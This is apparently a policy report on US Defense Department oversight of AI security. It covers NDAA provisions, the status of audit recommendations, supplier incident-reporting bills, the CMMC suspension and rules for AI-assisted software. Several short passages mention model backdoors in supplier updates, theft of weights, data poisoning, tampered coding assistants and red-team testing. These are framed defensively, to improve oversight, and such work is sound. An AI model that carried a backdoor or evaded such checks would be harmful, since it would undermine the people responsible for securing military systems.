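In report language accompanying the draft, the House Armed Services Committee directs officials to provide briefings and reports. The CDAO would have to brief the committee by 31 March 2027 on AI agents, including the security of different ways of running them in the cloud. The CIO, working with the NSA, would brief it by 1 March on a programme that looks for weaknesses in defence contractors' systems. A report due two weeks later would cover ways to find foreign influence over DOD-funded research.

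In one request, the committee asked for case studies of the War Data Platform, which succeeded Advana, and of GenAI.mil, DOD's general-purpose generative AI service, to show how easily data and AI software can move from one company's cloud to another. The request mainly concerns competition and resilience. It would also have been a good opportunity to ask whether the War Data Platform has the data agreements and validation checks that the inspector general found missing from Advana. The request and the inspector general's audit appeared in the same month, so the drafters may not have seen the audit in time.

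### What reached the compromise text

The House committee approved the 2027 bill by 44 votes to 12, but the full House first rejected the rule for debating it, by 224 to 198, according to the Congressional Research Service. In the Senate, a motion to limit debate on taking up the committee's version failed in July despite a 50 to 46 majority (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The House committee released a final version on 8 December (Smith, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, 2026).

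That text, the House Rules Committee's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), contains at least one new measure directly about AI security, a pilot programme in Section 234 for tools that automatically check the security of data used by AI systems. Such tools typically find where sensitive data is and who can reach it. The idea apparently came from Representative Richard McCormick, whose proposal for a three-year Army pilot was among the amendments the House Armed Services Committee considered. The tools could be quite useful for a repository like Advana, where they could have identified the holders of badly documented privileged accounts, although officials would still have had to determine which holders needed access.

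Negotiators also kept a section on cyber hardening for weapon platforms. The House draft would have extended an existing demonstration of near real-time monitoring to at least three more platforms. Another section of the compromise puts DOD's research security programme into permanent law, as the Senate committee's bill proposed.

The House proposals on incident reporting, cybersecurity duties and rapid deployment were part of a committee's draft, and negotiators commonly renumber, rewrite or drop such sections. The test repository in the May draft, for instance, moved from section 213 to section 217. Readers who want to rely on the three proposals can check for them in the compromise's title on cyberspace. The proposals will bind DOD only if the bill becomes law with them in it.

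### Making suppliers report

*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes another proposal, which Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, put forward in October 2026. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would give the secretary of defense 180 days to write reporting rules for companies whose AI deals with DOD are worth $100 million or more.

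The companies would have to tell DOD who can access their model weights and training, how they protect their models, and whether anyone has stolen or sabotaged them. They would report national security incidents, such as a theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovery, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days of discovering that the problem was "material". They would also certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate and complete.

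This would help address the Air Force's complaint to GAO that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency. Only the supplier can know whether one of its engineers has copied a model's weights, and DOD now depends largely on contracts to find out. The 90-day certificates might be as useful as the incident reports, because a company that has to sign one regularly has a reason to keep checking.

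One likely weakness is that a company would usually be the first to judge whether a vulnerability was material, so the seven days might not start until its lawyers had finished discussing it. Another is that the $100 million threshold would leave out smaller suppliers, which may have weaker security and whose models may do equally sensitive work. The GovInfo text of S. 4656, a different Senate bill from 2026, defines a covered contractor by whether it provides a frontier model to DOD, with no minimum value.

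Banks told Vincent that adversaries were working to steal sensitive technology and that DOD needed better visibility to stop insider threats. Gillibrand said DOD was moving towards deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". Neither mentioned an audit in the remarks Vincent reported. Their bill would add another place for companies to report. The task force's leaders are already planning an early-warning system for breaches, and it would make sense for one report to satisfy both the bill and that system.

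### From audit to bill: who is in charge?

The finding of unclear responsibility is the easiest to trace from the auditors to Congress. In 2022, GAO told DOD to define its offices' responsibilities when they worked together on AI. In 2024, the inspector general described the disagreement between the CDAO and the CIO. House staff drafted the review of cybersecurity duties in May 2026, and the Senate committee's bill the following month had its own section on responsibility for cyber matters in the secretary's office. In October, GAO found that the Responsible AI council still had no charter.

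Only the order of the audits and the legislation is known, not whether any audit led to legislation. Section 1512 of the 2026 act cites no audit, and neither do the House drafts on incident reporting, cybersecurity duties and rapid deployment. GAO's two audits from 2026 and the Advana audit all came after the 2026 act, so they cannot have influenced it. The October audit also came after the House draft.

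Lawmakers sometimes name the sources of their provisions. In the same House draft, a section on software budgets cites a numbered recommendation from a commission that reported in 2024. The Senate committee's bill has one section on carrying out GAO's recommendations about wargames in the Pacific and another on the inspector general's recommendations about the welfare of military dogs. The compromise text has a section on GAO's recommendations for the F-35 fighter. Congress can evidently turn audit recommendations into legal duties, but it has not openly done so for AI security.

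Committee staff read audits and talk to auditors, so the findings probably influenced the drafting somewhat. Other sources are just as plausible. Section 1512 tells DOD to analyse commercial products for protecting AI while it is running, and a company selling those products would have suggested the same thing. DOD also proposes changes to the law, and research institutes offer draft text. An early draft that identified the source of each passage would settle the question, but committees seldom publish such drafts.

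Congress may have chosen to protect some of the overlap that auditors complain about. In section 1508 of the 2026 act, it barred DOD from spending money to modify the powers of Cyber Command's commander. A few months later, House staff proposed a review of overlapping duties that explicitly included Cyber Command but would not let the secretary change anything that a law requires.

### Do new mandates make coordination harder?

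One objection is that Congress responds to poor coordination by creating more bodies that need to be coordinated. The 2026 act required four: a working group on how DOD defines and organises its data, the team for assessing AI models, a task force on isolated test environments and a steering committee on the future of AI. The president then created a task force and a clearinghouse, and the Senate committee's 2027 bill would add a cell for managing supply-chain risks.

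These bodies would need staff, and the CDAO has already struggled to fill its Responsible AI posts and to keep convening its existing council. A new committee could easily draw on the same few specialists, leaving them less time to test models.

Their tasks overlap too. DOD's policy under section 1512 and the assessment team's framework must both include standards for testing AI, and the framework must also contain security requirements. Section 1513 calls for security requirements for purchases, and in June 2026 the president asked for standard methods of testing AI in national security. A programme manager could end up with four slightly inconsistent documents on the same subject, written by different people.

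Part of this objection has a good answer. Some of the gaps exist because nobody had the job, and the only remedy is to give it to someone. Writing the policy in section 1512 requires no new organisation. House section 1501 would assign incident reports to a designated official, who could already work for DOD. House section 1502 would bar the secretary from creating a new office unless it was necessary for the review's goals. The drafters seem to have taken the objection seriously.

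On balance, the objection is strong against the new committees but fairly weak against the new duties. A committee can give each member a reason to wait for the others, while a duty with a named owner and a date makes it easier to see who has failed. The overlapping documents are the more urgent problem, and Congress could solve it without creating another body by naming one of them as the standard for testing and requiring the other offices to use it.

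## How agencies respond to the findings

Congress has not turned the main AI recommendations into law, so whether they are carried out depends mostly on the agencies that received them. DOD has agreed with most of the recommendations auditors have published but has completed fewer than it agreed with. The completed ones mostly required it to produce written documents.

### From agreement to closure

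Before publishing a report, auditors normally send the agency a draft and ask for written comments. The agency can agree with a recommendation, agree in part or reject it. If it agrees, it describes what it will do and by when, and the auditors check the evidence before they close the recommendation.

DOD's inspector general calls a recommendation "resolved" once managers agree to carry it out or propose something else that would fix the problem, and "closed" only after verifying the work. A recommendation can therefore be resolved but still open. The CDAO neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation on its charter and the accompanying instruction, but said it was in the process of issuing the instruction. In November 2024, the inspector general therefore called the recommendation resolved, left it open and asked for an update within 90 days.

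An agency can also change its response. DOD at first only partly agreed with GAO's December 2023 recommendation to put someone in charge of identifying its AI workforce, but it fully agreed in a corrective action plan filed in August 2024.

Auditors depend on the agency they audit for much of their evidence, which can be a problem when the evidence is secret. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Processes and Procedures for Addressing Information Requests* (2025) examined how the department answers GAO's requests and recommended that DoD and GAO agree on procedures for requests that involve highly sensitive information. Proof that an agency has fixed a weakness in a classified AI system would often be that sensitive.

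### Where the main recommendations stand

The table gives the latest public status of each recommendation. The recommendations all concern governance except those on Advana, which concern the security of data that AI tools may use.

| Recommendation | Auditor and date | Agency's response | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define DOD offices' roles when they work together on AI | GAO, March 2022 | Agreed | Open; DOD expects to finish by April 2027 |
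| Set up a regular review of the AI strategy | GAO, March 2022 | Agreed | Closed as implemented |
| Write department-wide guidance on buying AI | GAO, June 2023 | Agreed | Unclear |
| Assign responsibility for identifying DOD's AI workforce | GAO, December 2023 | Partly agreed, later agreed | Open; DOD estimated March 2027 but had sent nothing new by September 2025 |
| Set a timetable for that work | GAO, December 2023 | Partly agreed | Open; DOD planned to code AI jobs by September 2026 |
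| Make DOD's personnel plan consistent with its other plans on AI staff | GAO, December 2023 | Partly agreed | Open, partially addressed |
| Finish the plan for carrying out the AI strategy | DoD OIG, November 2024 | Neither agreed nor disagreed | Closed |
| Issue the CDAO's charter and instruction | DoD OIG, November 2024 | Neither agreed nor disagreed | Open in June 2026, though DOD has issued the charter |
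| Strengthen governance and oversight of AI at NSA | NSA's inspector general, by March 2025 | Agreed | Not public |
| Write a process for choosing and maintaining Maven's capabilities | Inspectors general of DOD and NGA, February 2026 | Full report is classified | At least one recommendation open in June 2026 |
| Collect and share lessons from AI purchases | GAO, April 2026 | Agreed | Open |
| Correct Advana's interface controls (12 recommendations) | DOD's inspector general, May 2026 | Agreed with at least seven, rejected four | Ten unresolved at publication |
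| Give the Responsible AI council a charter and address staffing | GAO, October 2026 | Agreed | Open |

FEDweek reported that DOD agreed to write the purchasing guidance. GAO did not include this recommendation among those it suggested Congress might enforce, so DOD may have since carried it out.

DOD's record on AI recommendations is mixed. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a July 2026 letter from the acting head of GAO to Defense Secretary Hegseth, reports that DOD had carried out 67 percent of the recommendations it received five years earlier, compared with 77 percent for the government as a whole. DOD has completed six of the seven AI recommendations from 2022, which is better than its average, but none of the three on the AI workforce. Ten recommendations are too few to show much about the department.

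AI recommendations also compete with many others for DOD's attention. DOD had 1,567 open recommendations in July, and GAO had marked 53 of them as priorities because they might significantly improve government operations. In its letter, GAO asked Hegseth to concentrate on military readiness, weapons purchases and financial management. AI was not one of these areas, but in one example GAO wanted the Navy to explain to its weapons programmes how to put cybersecurity requirements into contracts and check that suppliers meet them, which is much the same help that officials buying AI need.

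DOD's response to the workforce recommendations shows that an estimated completion date can mean little. DOD planned to finish coding its AI jobs in personnel databases by September 2026, but it warned that full implementation would need more money. As of September 2025, GAO had received no further update, and in May 2026 it still counted its earlier workforce recommendations as open, according to Bot Mutiny. DOD may have met the target since then, but no public record shows that it did.

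Work on the recommendation about roles is more visibly behind schedule. In September 2024, officials told GAO that the CDAO's charter would appear in October, followed by a directive defining each component's role in collaborating on AI. The charter came out a month late, in November, but the directive had still not appeared in August 2025, when the deputy secretary moved the CDAO and officials had to go back and revise the charter. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), he intended the move to carry out a White House instruction to drive AI adoption.

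### What closing a recommendation proves

An auditor closes a recommendation when the agency has carried it out. For AI recommendations to DOD, that has usually meant producing a document.

GAO had asked for documented procedures for reviewing the AI strategy. In March 2024 the CDAO issued guidance that described a yearly review, and GAO closed the recommendation on that basis. GAO did not mention in its published explanation whether anyone had carried out a review.

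Another closed recommendation called for common AI terminology. The CDAO satisfied GAO by publishing a set of definitions in September 2023. But when GAO followed up on its workforce audit, it found that DOD's plans still used inconsistent terms, so some planners had not adopted the definitions. For example, the personnel plan for 2024 and 2025 referred to both an "innovation workforce" and "digital talent", and both terms included AI staff.

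The Joint Common Foundation, a shared DOD platform for developing AI, offers the clearest warning that a closed recommendation does not mean a system is secure. GAO recommended a roadmap for bringing users onto the platform. DOD instead merged key parts of it into Advana and later stopped supporting the original. In September 2025 the CDAO told GAO that people across DOD had tested and adopted alternatives, and GAO accepted that this met the intent of its recommendation. Eight months later DOD's inspector general reported that five of 20 critical controls on Advana's connections were not effective. The two results are consistent because GAO had asked about planning and the inspector general had tested controls.

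Auditors can also close a security recommendation while the agency's models remain vulnerable. Suppose they tell an agency to log every copy of its model weights. The agency writes a policy and shows them a month of complete logs, and they close the recommendation. A thief could still take the weights from a backup server that nobody thought to include. The supplier might also deliver a new version of the model the following week that nobody has checked for a backdoor.

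Auditors could get stronger evidence by wording some recommendations differently. They could ask an agency to have a red team try to alter the model, fix any weaknesses the team finds, and repeat the exercise after each major update. The agency would then need test results to close the recommendation. Those results would not prove the system secure, since a red team can miss things, and the testing would cost much more than writing a policy.

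### The June 2026 follow-up

On 29 June 2026, DoW OIG announced that it would check the status of open recommendations from five earlier reports. They are the classified 2023 evaluation of language technology in defence intelligence agencies, the 2024 evaluation of the CDAO, the classified 2026 evaluation of Maven, and two advisories on quantum technologies, from September 2025 and January 2026. The announcement does not explain why a follow-up on AI includes quantum technologies.

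The evaluators will work at the research and engineering office, the personnel office, the CIO's office and NGA. They asked DOD to name two contacts within five days, including a senior executive, general or admiral who could deal with the inspector general's leaders if necessary.

The announcement's only stated reason for the follow-up is to establish where the recommendations stand, but there are other good reasons for it. The oldest of the five reports was almost three years old. The CDAO has moved since the 2024 evaluation, so the people who promised to finish its policies may no longer be responsible for them. Visiting the offices may also show whether anyone follows a policy, which is not clear from an emailed copy.

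The follow-up is a limited check on AI security. It covers only open recommendations, so the evaluators may not recheck work their office has already accepted. It also leaves out the May 2026 audit of Advana, the inspector general's most detailed public work on security in this area. The evaluators could add the audit, since they reserved the right to revise their objective.

DoW OIG does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026. Five months is a short time for an evaluation of this kind, and findings about the two classified reports may never become public.

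### Did DOD meet the deadlines in the 2026 act?

DOD does not appear to have announced either its AI cybersecurity policy, due on 16 June 2026, or its report to Congress on existing practices, due on 31 August.

That is weak evidence that DOD missed the deadlines. Section 1512, as AGORA reproduces it, does not require DOD to publish either document, and DOD may have restricted both because a list of gaps in its protection against AI attacks would help an attacker. The committees would know whether they had received the report. But unless somebody publishes the policy or confirms that it exists, outsiders cannot tell whether programme offices are working under new rules or still waiting for them.

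A late report would not be surprising, because Congress required about 1,400 reports from DOD in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, according to GAO figures cited by Fortune (2026). Emil Michael, who oversees the CDAO, described using AI to draft in five hours a report that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. He did not say that DOD had written the AI security report this way.

Faster drafting would help with the backlog, but someone would still have to answer the hardest questions in section 1512, such as which components monitor their models and which staff use unauthorised AI. A model that drafts from existing papers will repeat their errors. It would also need access to documents about DOD's weaknesses, so DOD would have to protect it particularly well.

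### The purchasing framework and the suspension of CMMC

DOD's progress on the security requirements for AI purchases in section 1513 is less clear. According to *CMMC for AI?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, Congress set no deadline for the framework itself but asked for a plan with milestones and a progress report by 16 June 2026. DOD could therefore still be drafting the framework without being late.

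In October 2026, DOD issued guidance on buying AI. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the guidance was meant to support President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Those directives concern a model's outputs, and the guidance is separate from the security framework.

Congress intended the framework to cover source code, model weights, and the data and methods used to develop a model, and to apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for DOD. Crowell & Moring lists data poisoning, which section 1512 does not name, among the risks the framework must address. The strictest requirements would apply to highly capable systems that attackers are most likely to want.

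Congress also told DOD to build the framework as an extension of its existing cybersecurity programmes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks that contractors protect sensitive but unclassified information. Contractors assess themselves in CMMC's first phase, and many would have needed an outside assessment in the second, which was to start on 10 November 2026.

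On 13 July 2026 DOD suspended the second phase of CMMC. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, identified two memos behind the change. Kirsten Davies, DOD's CIO, halted the transition, and Michael Duffey, its head of acquisition, told contracting officers to remove outside assessments from solicitations and existing contracts. For now, officers may require only self-assessments, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's client note *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026).

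DOD said it suspended third-party audits under CMMC Phase II because the program in its present form was "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the defence industry quickly, as quoted in Faegre Drinker's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Third-Party Audit Requirements* (2026). Cost was part of the complaint, and Regulatory Oversight (2026) cited a Small Business Administration estimate that certification can cost a small firm about $593,800. Contractors must still follow the underlying security rules and report cyber incidents.

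For AI, the suspension removes the most obvious way to verify a supplier's claims. Suppose the framework requires a company to restrict and log access to its model weights. An outside assessor would ask to see the access list, whereas under self-assessment DOD would receive the company's own statement that the list is in order. The company might answer honestly and still be wrong, much as the CDAO did not know that so many of Advana's access forms were faulty until auditors read them.

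DOD can continue without the second phase. It could write the AI requirements into its purchasing regulations, as Congress also told it to do, and use contract terms to inspect the most sensitive suppliers itself. The delay might even help if the redesigned CMMC covers AI from the start. The 60-day review was due to end in September. By late October, a task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

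The cost argument is also much weaker for leading AI companies, the suppliers that matter most here. In section 1513, Congress told DOD to weigh the benefits of security requirements against their costs, including slower AI development, and AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* notes that DOD must tailor the requirements accordingly. A bill of $593,800 could keep a small machine shop from bidding, but it is only about 0.3 percent of the $200 million ceiling on each of DOD's 2025 agreements with leading AI companies. A large company's assessment would probably cost more than a small firm's, but even a bill ten times as large would be about 3 percent of that ceiling. DOD could reasonably exempt small suppliers of ordinary parts and still require outside assessments of companies that hold the weights of its most capable models.

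Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. CMMC originated in the NDAA for fiscal year 2020, and DOD did not finalise it until autumn 2025. An AI framework that took as long would be finalised around the end of 2031.

### New rules for software and training

Two changes in late 2026 affect daily work more directly. Neither DOD's statements nor the news coverage attributes them to an audit.

A new DOD instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that DOD encourages components to use AI for writing software but tells them to treat the code as unverified. Developers remain accountable for the code and must put it through the same reviews and security tests as code written by people. A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety.

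These rules address the risk that an adversary could tamper with a coding assistant and so insert a subtle flaw into many programs at once. Teams must now record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. If DOD later learned that one version was faulty, and teams had kept good records, it could look for every program written with that version.

The instruction also forbids staff from putting non-public code or documentation into AI services that DOD neither runs nor has approved. For approved services, DOD wants contracts to guarantee that suppliers will not train outside models on its data. Before deploying an AI-enabled capability, components must check that they have adequately addressed its risks. They must then monitor its performance continuously, but three offices in GAO's survey could not confirm that anyone would do this monitoring.

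The instruction is about modernising software, so it is not the policy that section 1512 requires, although the two partly overlap. It still gives auditors a standard to measure against. An inspector general could pick 50 programs and ask for the records of the models used. Nobody has yet published a test like that.

The other change is to staff training. In November Mark Gorak, an official in the CIO's office, announced that AI would be a basic training requirement for all of DOD's cybersecurity roles (Vincent (2026), *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training*). This is more likely a response to a law than to an audit. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025) describes a duty to include AI-related challenges in cybersecurity training within a year of the act, by 18 December 2026.

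How much the courses improve AI security will depend on what they cover. Using AI to find intruders on a network is a different skill from recognising that someone has poisoned a model, and Gorak did not say how much time staff would spend on each. DOD is also about 24,000 people short in a cyber workforce of roughly 240,000, so newly trained staff will have a lot of other work.

Gorak could give those figures because DOD has defined 79 cybersecurity roles and counts the people in them. In 2023, GAO asked for the same kind of work on AI staff.

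### The argument over speed

DOD's January 2026 AI strategy puts the department on a "wartime footing" and sets new timelines for developing AI. It tells officials to measure new AI by its effect on military missions. There is a serious case for this approach, because rival countries are investing heavily in military AI, as GAO points out, and a useful system does no good while it waits for approval. Commercial models also improve so quickly that one may be out of date by the time it passes a slow review.

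Delay can even harm security, because an analyst with no approved AI tool may be tempted to paste a document into an unapproved one. A policy against this is easier to enforce when the approved tool is good.

In its October 2026 audit, GAO accepted the goal of speed and argued that DOD must develop AI responsibly so that military personnel can adopt it quickly and with confidence. DOD made the same argument for Responsible AI in 2022. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Oliverio that responsible AI should mean the same thing as AI that works in operations.

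The evidence supports GAO's view on roles better than its view on trust. The Air Force, for example, lost time to poor coordination when it struggled to obtain other components' practices. GAO has not shown that systems with more oversight reach users sooner. DOD could test this by comparing how long its components take to field similar tools and how often they have to withdraw them.

An operator who has come to trust Maven may be less likely to question it when it labels a launcher as a lorry. That trust helps only if somebody has tested the system against attack and keeps testing it as the model changes, and the new timelines may not allow enough time for those tests.

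Defining roles takes much less time. DOD agreed in 2022 to define them and now estimates it will finish in April 2027, 15 months after the department was told in the strategy to move quickly. Until then, an office that wants to move quickly still has to work out whose permission it needs.
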